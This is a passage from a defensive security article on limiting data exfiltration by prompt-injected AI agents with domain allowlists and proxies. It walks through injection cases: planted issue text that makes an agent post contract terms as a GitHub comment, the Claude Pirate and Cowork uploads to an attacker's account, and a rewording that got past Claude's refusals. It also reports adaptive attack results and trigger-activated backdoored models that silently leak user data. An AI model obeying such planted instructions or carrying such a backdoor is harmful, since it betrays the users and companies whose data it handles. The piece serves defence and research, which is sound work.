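If the server worked as in the sketch, `globalOutbound` would not apply to the request, because Cloudflare documents it as an option for dynamic Workers and the request would come from the parent. Only a check in the server's own code could stop the request. The agent also supplies the specification, so a hijacked agent might be able to supply one that contains the attacker's address. The sketch leaves out too much to be sure.

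deeflect also writes that the server "can only make outbound requests to explicitly allowlisted domains". That is too broad for the README's version, since the option restricts the sandboxed code and leaves the parent's own network access alone. The weekly download of API specifications, for example, doesn't go through the gateway unless the developer routes it there.

GitHub's work on its own agents is good evidence that where a filter runs matters more than which network layer it works at. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the security of GitHub Agentic Workflows, assumes that the agent will try to read things it shouldn't and send messages through unintended channels. The lowest-level protections must hold even if a hijacked program runs whatever code it wants inside its container. That rules out any check that the agent's code can alter, whether the check reads IP addresses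 or whole requests.

Firewall rules work at the network level, but a program with the right privileges can delete them. In the design described in GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the setup program therefore gives up its permission to change the rules before it starts the agent. Similarly, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, the company's OpenShell sandbox for agents blocks a type of system connection through which a program could rewrite the machine's routing tables and firewall rules.

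### The first attempt fails

With the gateway in place, the attack on the company's server goes as before until the agent gives `execute` its short program.

The program's Notion requests go to `api.notion.com`. The gateway finds that domain on the list, adds the company's key and forwards the requests, so the text of the contract page arrives in the sandbox. The program then sends the text to `crash-diagnostics.example`. The runtime hands the request to the gateway, which finds no matching entry, writes the domain to the log and returns error 403. The server never opens a connection to the attacker's machine, so the attacker receives nothing.

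The planted instruction would have succeeded without the allowlist, so the list prevented a theft. The server refuses any domain that isn't on the list, even a harmless typo, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. Rewording the issue many times may eventually fool the model, but it won't add `crash-diagnostics.example` to the list.

The agent is still hijacked, however. The planted paragraph remains in its context window, and the agent can still use all four services. The model also receives the error and may try something else, so the error message shouldn't list the allowed domains, which would show the model where to try next. The log entry may be the company's only sign that anything happened, and it's useful only if someone reads it.

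### GitHub's firewall

A gateway like Cloudflare's works because the runtime controls everything the sandboxed code can do. GitHub has a harder problem because its agents run ordinary programs on a virtual machine, and any of those programs might open its own connections. To handle this, GitHub combines a firewall with a proxy. *Security Architecture*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes an early version in detail.

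The agent runs in one container, and a proxy called Squid runs in another. When a program in the agent's container tries to reach a website, firewall rules inside the container redirect the connection to Squid, even if the program ignores the usual proxy settings. Squid reads the domain name from the SNI field without decrypting anything. If the domain is on the allowlist, Squid opens the connection and passes the encrypted traffic through. If not, the program gets a 403 error.

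A second set of firewall rules runs on the host machine, outside the containers. These rules let Squid reach the internet and drop all other traffic from the containers' network, except traffic to Squid and to two specified DNS servers. Without the firewall, programs could ignore the proxy. But the firewall alone is poorly suited to enforcing a domain list because it filters by IP address, and large hosting companies serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses.

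GitHub Next also guards against an agent starting a new container with unrestricted network access. It replaces the normal Docker command, which runs containers, with a wrapper script that removes dangerous network options and attaches the new container to the filtered network. But the wrapper sits inside the agent's container, where the agent might find the original command or a bug in the script, so GitHub Next uses the host's rules as a backstop.

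If the Squid proxy crashes, traffic stops, and if the redirection inside the agent's container fails, the host's rules drop the traffic. Traffic gets out in only one of the failures GitHub Next lists, when an attacker with administrator rights on the host deletes the rules. GitHub Next accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read every secret on the machine.

GitHub Next illustrates the design with an attack very close to the running example. A GitHub issue contains a command that sends the agent's access token to `evil.com`, and the agent runs it. Squid blocks the request, and the command prints a 403 error. Cloudflare's gateway would give the same protection by quite different means.

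GitHub Next adds that an attacker would have to defeat all three enforcement points, the two sets of firewall rules and Squid, to get data out. This is true only for unlisted destinations, because an attacker who can use a listed domain doesn't have to defeat any of the three.

### What a filter loses without decryption

GitHub Next writes that Squid logs the "full URL" of the blocked request. That can't be right for an `https` address if Squid doesn't decrypt the traffic, because everything after the domain name is encrypted. The log would show that something tried to reach `evil.com`, but not the token the agent tried to send in the rest of the address.

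Once Squid lets a program connect to `api.notion.com`, it can't distinguish between reading the notes on known bugs, reading the contract page and writing to a page somewhere else, because they all look like the same encrypted connection to the same domain. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that each permitted destination is a possible route for stolen data.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic also can't verify that the hostname it reads is the site being reached. Anthropic says the default proxy for its agent sandbox checks the hostname supplied by the program, and that code in the sandbox may be able to use a permitted name to reach a different site. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

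In TLS termination, the proxy presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox, decrypts the request, checks it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. GitHub Next considered mitmproxy, a tool that does this, and agreed that it might catch stolen data in the body of a request. It chose Squid instead because decryption requires installing a new certificate authority (an issuer whose certificates a program trusts) in the sandbox and breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate from a service.

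GitHub has since added decryption as an option. By May 2026, the README of GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* (2025) listed a setting called SSL Bump, which administrators must turn on before they can write rules about full web addresses. It also listed an optional scan for sensitive data. By default, the firewall filters only by domain.

Decryption creates a risk that GitHub Next doesn't mention. A proxy that decrypts everything handles every key and document in readable form, so a break-in at the proxy exposes them all. This adds little risk for a shared execution server, which already handles the keys and documents. It adds more for a company that wants to filter the traffic of an agent running on an employee's laptop with the employee's own logins.

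### OpenShell's rules for programs and paths

OpenShell, by contrast, decrypts traffic by default. As with GitHub's firewall, all traffic has to go through a proxy. The sandbox has its own separate network where programs can reach only the proxy, so a program can't bypass it by ignoring the proxy settings. The proxy refuses connections to any destination that isn't in the policy, a text file that the administrator writes.

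The policy can include conditions that Cloudflare's simple gateway and GitHub's basic list lack, starting with which program makes the connection. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the destination and the program must both match an entry in the same block of the policy, so an administrator can let GitHub's command-line tool reach `api.github.com` but block `curl` from it. The proxy identifies the program through the operating system and records a fingerprint of its file the first time it appears. If someone replaces the file during the session, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection.

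Per-program network rules would help less on a shared execution server. The code that sorts issues and the code that steals a contract page would both run in the same JavaScript engine, so the same rule would probably apply to both. These rules are more useful on a developer's machine, where a package installer, a code editor and an agent all need access to different parts of the internet.

For destinations that the policy marks `protocol: rest`, a label for ordinary web APIs, the proxy checks each request's method and path. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a rule permits POST requests to `/repos/*/issues`, where the asterisk stands for one section of the path. For other destinations, the proxy checks only the address, port and program, and if those are allowed, it lets any data through.

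But the label doesn't block anything by itself. NVIDIA states that request rules default to `audit` mode, in which the proxy records a violation and forwards the request anyway. The proxy refuses requests that break these rules only if an administrator sets `enforcement: enforce`. The default makes sense while someone is working out which requests an agent needs, but it's easy to forget. If an administrator wrote careful rules for Notion and never changed the mode, the proxy would log the theft without stopping it.

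None of this affects the first attempt in the example, because OpenShell refuses unlisted destinations in every mode. The proxy would block `crash-diagnostics.example` and show the request to the operator, who can approve it. This is a convenient way to build a list, but it gives the attacker another chance. The issue describes the transfer as "diagnostics", the domain name matches that description, and the operator may be approving a dozen similar requests at the time. Approval adds the domain to the policy until someone destroys the sandbox, so one careless approval would also permit every later attempt.

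### A filter around the wrong program

An allowlist enforced outside the model's reach still can't block traffic that doesn't pass through the enforcement point. The Copilot coding agent, a separate GitHub product from Agentic Workflows, has a firewall that is on by default. According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers.

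A shared execution server is an MCP server. If the company's agent ran behind the Copilot firewall, the contract terms would still get out even if the firewall worked perfectly, because the request to `crash-diagnostics.example` would come from the shared server, possibly in another company's data centre. Even a firewall that covered the agent completely would detect only its connection to the shared server, which the company has to allow.

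GitHub Agentic Workflows closes this gap for servers that a company runs itself. GitHub describes a design in which the agent reaches its MCP servers through a gateway outside its own container, and custom servers run in separate containers with their own domain lists. A company that uses someone else's hosted server can't do this and has to rely on the operator's list and the operator's claim that it works.

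The company may need to filter traffic from both the shared server and the agent's own environment. An agent with a command line or a web browser can send data out without using the shared server, so the server's allowlist wouldn't apply.

### Does the self-hosted version have the same protection?

People can run Universal CodeMode themselves in two ways, and how the allowlist is enforced probably differs between them. The README in ecosyste.ms's index explains one way, deploying the server to their own Cloudflare account. That runs the same code on the same platform, so the sandbox and its allowlist should work as they do on the public server.

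The other way is to install a package on one's own computer, which deeflect presents as the choice for people who don't want to use Cloudflare. Neither the blog post nor the README mentions a network filter for this version. The README's diagram puts the host allowlist inside a box labelled "Cloudflare Worker", and the project's home page, codemode's *Give your AI agent access to any API in ~1,000 tokens*, says that a Cloudflare Worker sandboxes all code execution.

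The package comes through npm, which distributes software for Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node doesn't restrict network access by default. Deno, a competing product, does, and its *Security and permissions* page describes Node as giving even third-party code full access to the system. If the local version runs the model's code directly in Node, nothing would stop that code from contacting `crash-diagnostics.example`. The code might also be able to read the API key, because the README tells users to put it in an environment variable, a setting that running programs can normally read.

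The local version may not have a domain allowlist. Cloudflare's development tools can run its sandbox software on an ordinary computer, and the package might include that software, but nothing in the project's descriptions suggests that it does. Users should assume the local version has no list until they check.

A user can test the allowlist in a minute by asking the agent to use the `execute` tool to fetch a harmless page from a domain that isn't on the list, such as `example.com`. If the page comes back, the filter isn't working. An error from the filter itself suggests that it is working, but a refusal by the model doesn't, because an attacker may find wording that the model accepts.

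Some people will choose the local version for security, since it keeps their keys off a stranger's server. They may lose the domain allowlist without realising it. They can get one back by running the package inside a sandbox that filters the package's network traffic. For example, GitHub's firewall can wrap a command on a Linux machine that has Docker, with the permitted domains listed before the command.

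## What do experiments show about stopping theft in the model and at the network?

In the issue-sorting example, the model followed the planted instructions and the gateway refused the request. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested both steps on a working agent that summarizes web pages. They planted instructions in the pages and recorded every request that reached a server that stood in for the attacker's.

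### The page that asks for a key

The agent was a Python program built around qwen2.5:7b, an open model that is small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When the user mentioned a web address, the program fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the context window, which also held a secret in plain text. The model could make web requests. The user always asked the agent to summarize the page.

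In the published example, the planted text is in the page's meta description, a line of code that people reading the page don't see. It tells the model to "verify connectivity" before it responds, by requesting an address on the attacker's server with the user's API key added to the end.

Lan and colleagues planted instructions in a page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects. The instructions were for the model to send the secret either in one request or in four pieces, each sent separately. They ran each of the sixteen combinations thirty times.

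In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. The abstract gives 0.89, which matches the rate for redirected pages. No requests reached the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the planted text was the cause. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal, so a safety check that reads only the answer would have missed the theft.

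The 88% counts runs in which a request reached the attacker, whether or not it carried the secret. This distinction hardly matters for the single-request attacks, in which 238 of 240 runs contacted the attacker and 96.7% of runs had sensitive data in the first request. It matters a lot for the split attacks, because about 77% of those runs contacted the attacker but only 26.3% had sensitive data in the first request. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but don't report one.

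One of the figures for split attacks must also be wrong. The share of runs with sensitive data somewhere in the first three requests is given as 15.8%, lower than the share for the first request alone, which is impossible under the paper's own definition. Splitting a key probably helps to hide it, since a fragment such as "SECR" is hard to recognize as part of a key. It is unclear how reliably a small model can do this.

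### Eight defences against one attack

To compare defences, Lan and colleagues took the simplest version of the attack, with the instruction in the page's body and the secret in one request. They ran it thirty times without a defence and thirty times under each of these:

| Defence | What it does | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
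| Stricter system prompt | Tells the model never to follow instructions from web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiter tags | Put web content between tags that label it untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and tags | Both of the above | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | Refuses any domain outside a list of four | 100% | 0% |
| Redirect detection | Refuses bare IP addresses, certain domain endings, and paths with words such as "collect" or "steal" | 83.3% | 0% |
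| Keyword filter | Refuses addresses with words such as "api_key" or "token" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy detection | Refuses long, random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of them | | 0% | 0% |

The tags had no effect on their own. The stricter prompt stopped a third of the attacks, leaving 20 successes in 30 runs. Adding the tags to that prompt lowered the successes to 17, a difference that could easily be chance. With the allowlist in place, the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked every attempt.

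The other zeros are less convincing. The attacker's domain was `evil-collector.net`, and redirect detection doesn't refuse domains for ending in `.net`. The word "collect" in the address probably triggered the filter, and an attacker could rename the path.

The keyword and entropy filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so neither should change how often the model attempts theft. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with the keyword filter and to zero with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while the entropy check is running. But their description of the check doesn't mention telling the model about it, so something else may have differed between the runs, and these two results are poor evidence that scanning works.

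### No run tried a permitted domain

Every request in the defence test went to `evil-collector.net`, which the researchers chose because no reasonable allowlist would include it. Their allowlist had three addresses belonging to a fictional company, plus `example.com`. No planted instruction told the model to send anything to those four addresses.

The 100% block rate therefore shows that an allowlist refuses names that aren't on it, as any correct text comparison would. The result is still useful because it confirms that a rule outside the model holds even when the attacker fully controls the model. But it can't show how much theft an allowlist would prevent if the attacker knew or guessed what was on it. Lan and colleagues concede that attackers could use compromised legitimate sites, or trusted sites with links that forward visitors elsewhere.

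The example company's list is harder to defend because strangers can open accounts on GitHub, Notion and Slack. A more relevant test would give the attacker an account on one of the listed services and plant an instruction to send the secret there. It would then measure how often the model complies and whether anything stops the request, two questions that *Silent Egress* leaves unanswered.

The 88% probably doesn't carry over to other agents either. Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by putting the secret in the context window and using almost no system prompt. They also tested only one small model. Tests of larger models don't support their argument that better instruction-following might make those models more likely to follow planted instructions.

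### How often newer models obey

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest, sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, to see how often models follow planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and did not mention it in its final answer, much like the silent leaks in the eBay test.

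Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was about 3.2% overall. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that call tools, the kind that would use a shared execution server, and in 2.5% of attempts against coding agents. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

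Dziemian and colleagues found that more capable models were slightly more resistant to attack, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored almost the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is.

These rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a stranger filing a GitHub issue would have neither advantage. But the average also includes beginners' first attempts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

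Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a model) includes a benchmark of attacks from a red-teaming competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Muse Spark, the best model from any developer other than Anthropic, had a 15-attempt rate of 16.5%. Anthropic was comparing its own product with its rivals', so an outside check would be useful, but the gap is large.

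The same document shows how much the setting matters. Professional attackers had ten tries at each of 129 browser tasks, with the extra safeguards switched off. They succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 29.7% against another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had come second on the competition benchmark, with a 2.6% attack success rate within 15 attempts. A good score on one test evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on another, and none of these tests used a search-and-execute server. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most other models. VentureBeat, writing about the card for the earlier Opus 4.8, noted that other developers don't break down their figures by setting.

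Anthropic then repeated the browser test with its safeguards on, including one that flags suspicious incoming text and another that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) calls this a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

This is a very good result, but 1,290 failed attempts don't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.23%, all 1,290 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty. The safeguards are also part of Anthropic's own products, so a company that connects an agent to its own shared server through other software may not have them.

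### What happens when the attacker adapts

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In one of their methods, a program writes candidate attacks, tries them on the defended model, keeps the ones that came closest to succeeding, has a language model write variations on them, and repeats the process. Another method trains a model to write attacks by rewarding it for success. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

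The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some defences were similar to those in the eBay test, such as spotlighting, which marks off text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks had succeeded against these as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack.

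Detectors, separate models that look for planted instructions, did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call, the instruction must have come from the document. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

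Many of the winning texts look like office procedure. One claims that a policy requires a "credential validation" before the agent can continue, and the validation consists of inviting an outsider to the company's Slack. The planted issue in the example uses the same trick with its "diagnostics". A detector that flagged every such sentence would also flag a lot of legitimate paperwork.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, the detector's confidence score after each try. Few criminals would have that much help. The paper is good evidence that these defences guarantee no minimum level of protection, but much weaker evidence of how often they'd fail against an ordinary attacker. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection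 Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues independently got past all eight agent defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

All twelve defences act on the model or on its input and output text, not on the network, so the paper isn't direct evidence against domain allowlists. Its criticism of fixed attacks still applies to the eBay experiment. An attacker would adapt to a model's training by looking for better wording, and to an allowlist by looking for a permitted domain to use instead of `evil-collector.net`.

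Anthropic cites the paper in its system card and now tests with adaptive attackers. For coding tasks, however, it used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had been trained against earlier models. This attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. One trained against Opus 5 might do better, and a public bounty programme that would let people try was still in preparation.

### Small rates and many attempts

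Suppose that 1% of planted instructions succeed. This is close to a published figure: Anthropic measured 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in browser tests with its improved safeguards on. The chance that one attempt fails is then 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the chance that two both fail is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that a hundred all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.366. So the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.366, about 63%. In general, with a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, it is

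1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once by the 69th attempt. At the 0.2% rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5, an attacker would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and about an 86% chance in a thousand.

Only calls that bring in text from outsiders count as attempts. A shared server may run thousands of calls a day, and most will fetch the company's own data. But each agent on the server that reads email, issues or web pages gives outsiders another way to inject instructions.

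The 63% figure rests on a weak assumption, that attempts succeed or fail independently. If the 1% average came from one company in a hundred whose agent always obeys, while the other ninety-nine never do, a hundred attempts on a single company would succeed only 1% of the time. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, and published tests allow a comparison. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The rest come from the Opus 5 system card, except for the column for independent attempts, which applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

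| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

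(That Opus 4.5 also reaches 63% at a hundred attempts is a coincidence, since it starts from 4.7% and not from 1%.)

The formula overestimates every time, by a little for ten attempts and by a lot for a hundred or more. Some scenarios are harder than others, and once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts are mostly against the hard ones. So 63% is too high for one attacker who keeps trying against one agent, unless the attacker learns from the failures. It fits better when the attempts are spread across a hundred unrelated companies and the attacker doesn't mind which one is breached. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts are also more likely to be noticed.

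Even with that correction, a model that resisted 99.44% of attempts failed at least once in a third of the coding scenarios. Repeated attempts don't increase the chance of getting past a domain list in this way.

### A model trained to steal

The figures so far describe models whose makers wanted them to resist attacks. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) examines an attack called Back-Reveal, in which the model itself is malicious and nobody plants an instruction in a document. The attacker takes an open model, trains it further on a few thousand examples, and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as an assistant for some specialist group.

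The extra training installs a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The triggers are ordinary words that the target group already uses. For people who stream video, the trigger might be a question that mentions both OBS, a recording program, and Twitch, a streaming site. The model then looks up what the agent has stored about the user, such as name, location and contact details, encodes it, and puts it into a web request that looks like a search. The request goes to the attacker's server, which sends back a relevant answer, so the user sees nothing strange. The answer can also steer the conversation toward details the attacker still lacks.

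Zhang and Pei planted a backdoor of this kind in three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The trigger worked between 94% and 99% of the time. With triggers of two words or more, the backdoor went off by mistake on at most 0.3% of unrelated questions. Scores on a general test of quality fell by less than 1%, so a company testing the model before using it would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

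They also tested two products that screen retrieved text for planted instructions, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. The attacker's steering replies got through the whole chain of filters 87% and 81% of the time. These products scan search results but not what the agent sends out, so they could not stop the theft itself. Zhang and Pei recommend restricting the agent's web tools to approved hosts but leave testing that to future work.

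An allowlist would probably stop the version they built, as it did in the eBay test, because the stolen data goes to a server that no company would have listed. The measured resistance to injection would not help, because this attack doesn't use injection. Companies that rent models from the large developers face little risk from this attack. The risk is greater for a shared server like deeflect's, where agents run on models from several sources, if one of those models is a free download that nobody has traced to its maker.

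## Can data leave through a domain that is on the list?

Yes, and the attacker often needs little skill. The attacks that an allowlist stopped sent the stolen data to a server that no company would have listed. An attacker who knows that the company uses GitHub can have the data sent to GitHub instead.

A permitted domain is safe only if outsiders, meaning anyone the company hasn't chosen to share the data with, can't read anything the agent is able to write there. Writing includes posting a comment or uploading a file. It also includes some requests that look like reading, because a web address can contain text and whoever runs the destination can log it. This applies to everything the domain accepts from the agent's code, even if the agent's job doesn't require it.

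A company can easily meet this condition for a domain it runs for itself, such as an internal database with no outside accounts. It is harder to meet for the services people want to connect to agents, because most are multi-tenant, meaning that one domain hosts many customers' accounts. Every Notion customer's software reaches Notion through `api.notion.com`, and an attacker can become a Notion customer for free. A gateway that compares only the domain can't distinguish the company's workspace from the attacker's.

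### Whose account, and whose key

Data can leave through a multi-tenant service in two ways, which need different fixes.

The agent can use the company's own account to write data somewhere an outsider can read it, such as a comment on a public issue, an email to a stranger or a file with a public link. This is the confused deputy problem again. The damage depends on what the company's key permits. For example, the agent can't leak data in a comment if the key doesn't allow it to post comments.

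The agent can also upload data to an account that the attacker has with the same service. The planted text includes the attacker's key, and the agent reads the private data with the company's key and uploads it with the attacker's. To the service, this looks like a customer storing a file in their own account. Reducing the permissions of the company's key to a minimum doesn't prevent the upload, because the upload doesn't use that key. A company-wide ban on public links doesn't prevent it either, because the file is private in the attacker's account. The upload also won't appear in the company's own records at the service.

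Credential injection keeps the company's key from getting out, but in this attack the agent uses the attacker's key. If the gateway replaces any key already attached to the request with the company's, the upload fails or ends up in the company's own account. If it adds a key only when none is present, the attacker's key goes through. Some services also read the key from somewhere other than the usual header. Telegram's bot API, for instance, takes it as part of the web address, so replacing the header would have no effect.

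In the version of Universal CodeMode described in deeflect's blog post, the agent supplies the key, so an attacker's key would work as well as the company's. The README's version is safer, but the README doesn't specify what happens if the code attaches a key.

### The second attempt succeeds

When the gateway refused the request to `crash-diagnostics.example`, the attacker learned only that nothing had arrived. The attacker can easily open another issue. This one also begins as a bug report, but further down the attacker asks for the contract terms in a comment under the issue, supposedly as part of the sorting procedure.

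The model follows the instruction. Its program reads the contract page from `api.notion.com`, as before, and then sends the text to `api.github.com` as a comment. The gateway finds both domains on the list, adds the right key to each request and forwards them. GitHub accepts the comment because the company's key has permission to post comments, which the agent needs for commenting on duplicates when it sorts issues. The attacker can now read the contract terms on a public page without logging in. By default GitHub also emails new comments to the person who opened the issue, so deleting the comment wouldn't undo the leak.

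The first attempt left a refused domain in the log, but this one left only two permitted requests, much like the hundreds before them. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes, warns that a log of this kind of theft contains only a successful, authorized API call.

If the company finds out and removes the agent's permission to comment, the agent can still use SendGrid to reply to people who have reported bugs, including the attacker. An email to the attacker would differ from the agent's normal replies only in its content, so even a rule that limited recipients to people who had reported bugs would let it through.

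Data is less likely to leak through the company's own Notion or Slack account, because outsiders normally can't see into a private workspace. But each service uses one API domain for all its customers, so an attacker's key could work on either unless the gateway replaces it. Data can leave through all four domains on the company's list.

### A salary in a pull request

In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on GitHub's MCP server that went entirely through the victim's own account. An issue planted in a public repository contained a request for information about the repository's owner. Claude 4 Opus then opened a public pull request that revealed the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary, and the owner's plans to move to South America.

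Every request in this attack went to GitHub. A domain allowlist with GitHub as its only entry would have permitted all of them.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. Invariant recommended monitoring agents and limiting each one to a single repository per session, and it offers products that do both. The one-repository rule would have stopped the Pacman attack, but it wouldn't protect the company in the example, whose agent works in one repository and takes the contract terms from Notion.

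GitHub doesn't seem to have answered the report directly. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page on one developer's project site, found no response and noted that someone's later attempt to reproduce the attack went stale without an official reply. In August 2025, however, GitHub (2025) announced that the hosted version of its server now scans the inputs of tool calls to public repositories and by default blocks calls that contain an exposed secret. This should catch a leaked API key, but probably not a salary or contract terms, which look like ordinary prose.

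In December, GitHub (2025) added automatic cleaning of incoming content and an optional "Lockdown mode". In this mode, according to GitHub, the server shows the agent only issues, comments and other items written by people who have permission to change the repository's code. That would have stopped the Pacman attack and would stop both attacks on the example company. But it would also hide nearly all the bug reports, which come from strangers and are the reason the agent reads GitHub.

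The firewall and proxy in GitHub Agentic Workflows don't prevent leaks through listed domains either. The GitLost attack that Levi disclosed in July 2026 worked without contacting an unlisted domain.

### An upload to a stranger's account

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude make network requests from the sandbox where it runs code. The default setting limited the sandbox to a short list of domains, mostly sites that distribute software libraries. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, noticed that the first domain on the list was Anthropic's own API, `api.anthropic.com`.

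Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the attack Rehberger built on this. Anthropic's API can store files and accepts up to 30 megabytes at a time. Rehberger planted instructions and a key to his own Anthropic account in a document, then acted as a user and asked Claude to summarize it. Claude retrieved the user's most recent conversation, saved it as a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account.

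The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused further attempts for a while, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious. Rehberger got past the refusals by rewording his instructions, but he has not published the exact wording.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Within an hour, Anthropic's bug-reporting program closed the report as out of scope, on the grounds that it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that it was a security vulnerability because the fault lay in the default network settings and an adversary could exploit it. On 30 October Anthropic told him that such reports were in scope and that closing his had been a mistake in its process.

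The same weakness then appeared in a second product, Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that Anthropic released in January 2026. By default, Cowork restricts outgoing web traffic to a list of domains to stop this kind of theft (Willison, 2026). Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same upload worked there. PromptArmor, a security company that assesses AI products, hid instructions in a Word document that a user might download from a forum. When asked to analyze a folder of property files, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

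That test used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in a different scenario. Opus 4.5 did best in the Gray Swan contest, but its good score there didn't protect users from a gap in the domain list.

In its account of the Cowork leak, published in late May 2026, Anthropic said the proxy let the file through because it recognized the domain of Anthropic's API. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function the domain offers. By listing its own API, Anthropic had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

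To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that reads the traffic to its API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the token that Anthropic issued for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The check has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. In October, Rehberger had similarly suggested that the sandbox should let Claude reach only the logged-in user's account.

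Anthropic's allowlist proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same rule would also have let the file through. Anthropic therefore seems a little harsh in describing the proxy as the piece that failed and concluding that software a company builds for itself is often the weakest part. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to fix the problem, since it runs the service and issues the tokens. A company that lists Notion or Slack needs a separate check for each service, and has to know where each one reads its keys.

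### Five dollars for a trusted domain

Rehberger's attack used a domain that still belonged to its rightful owner, but in the case Noma Security named ForcedLeak, the domain was for sale.

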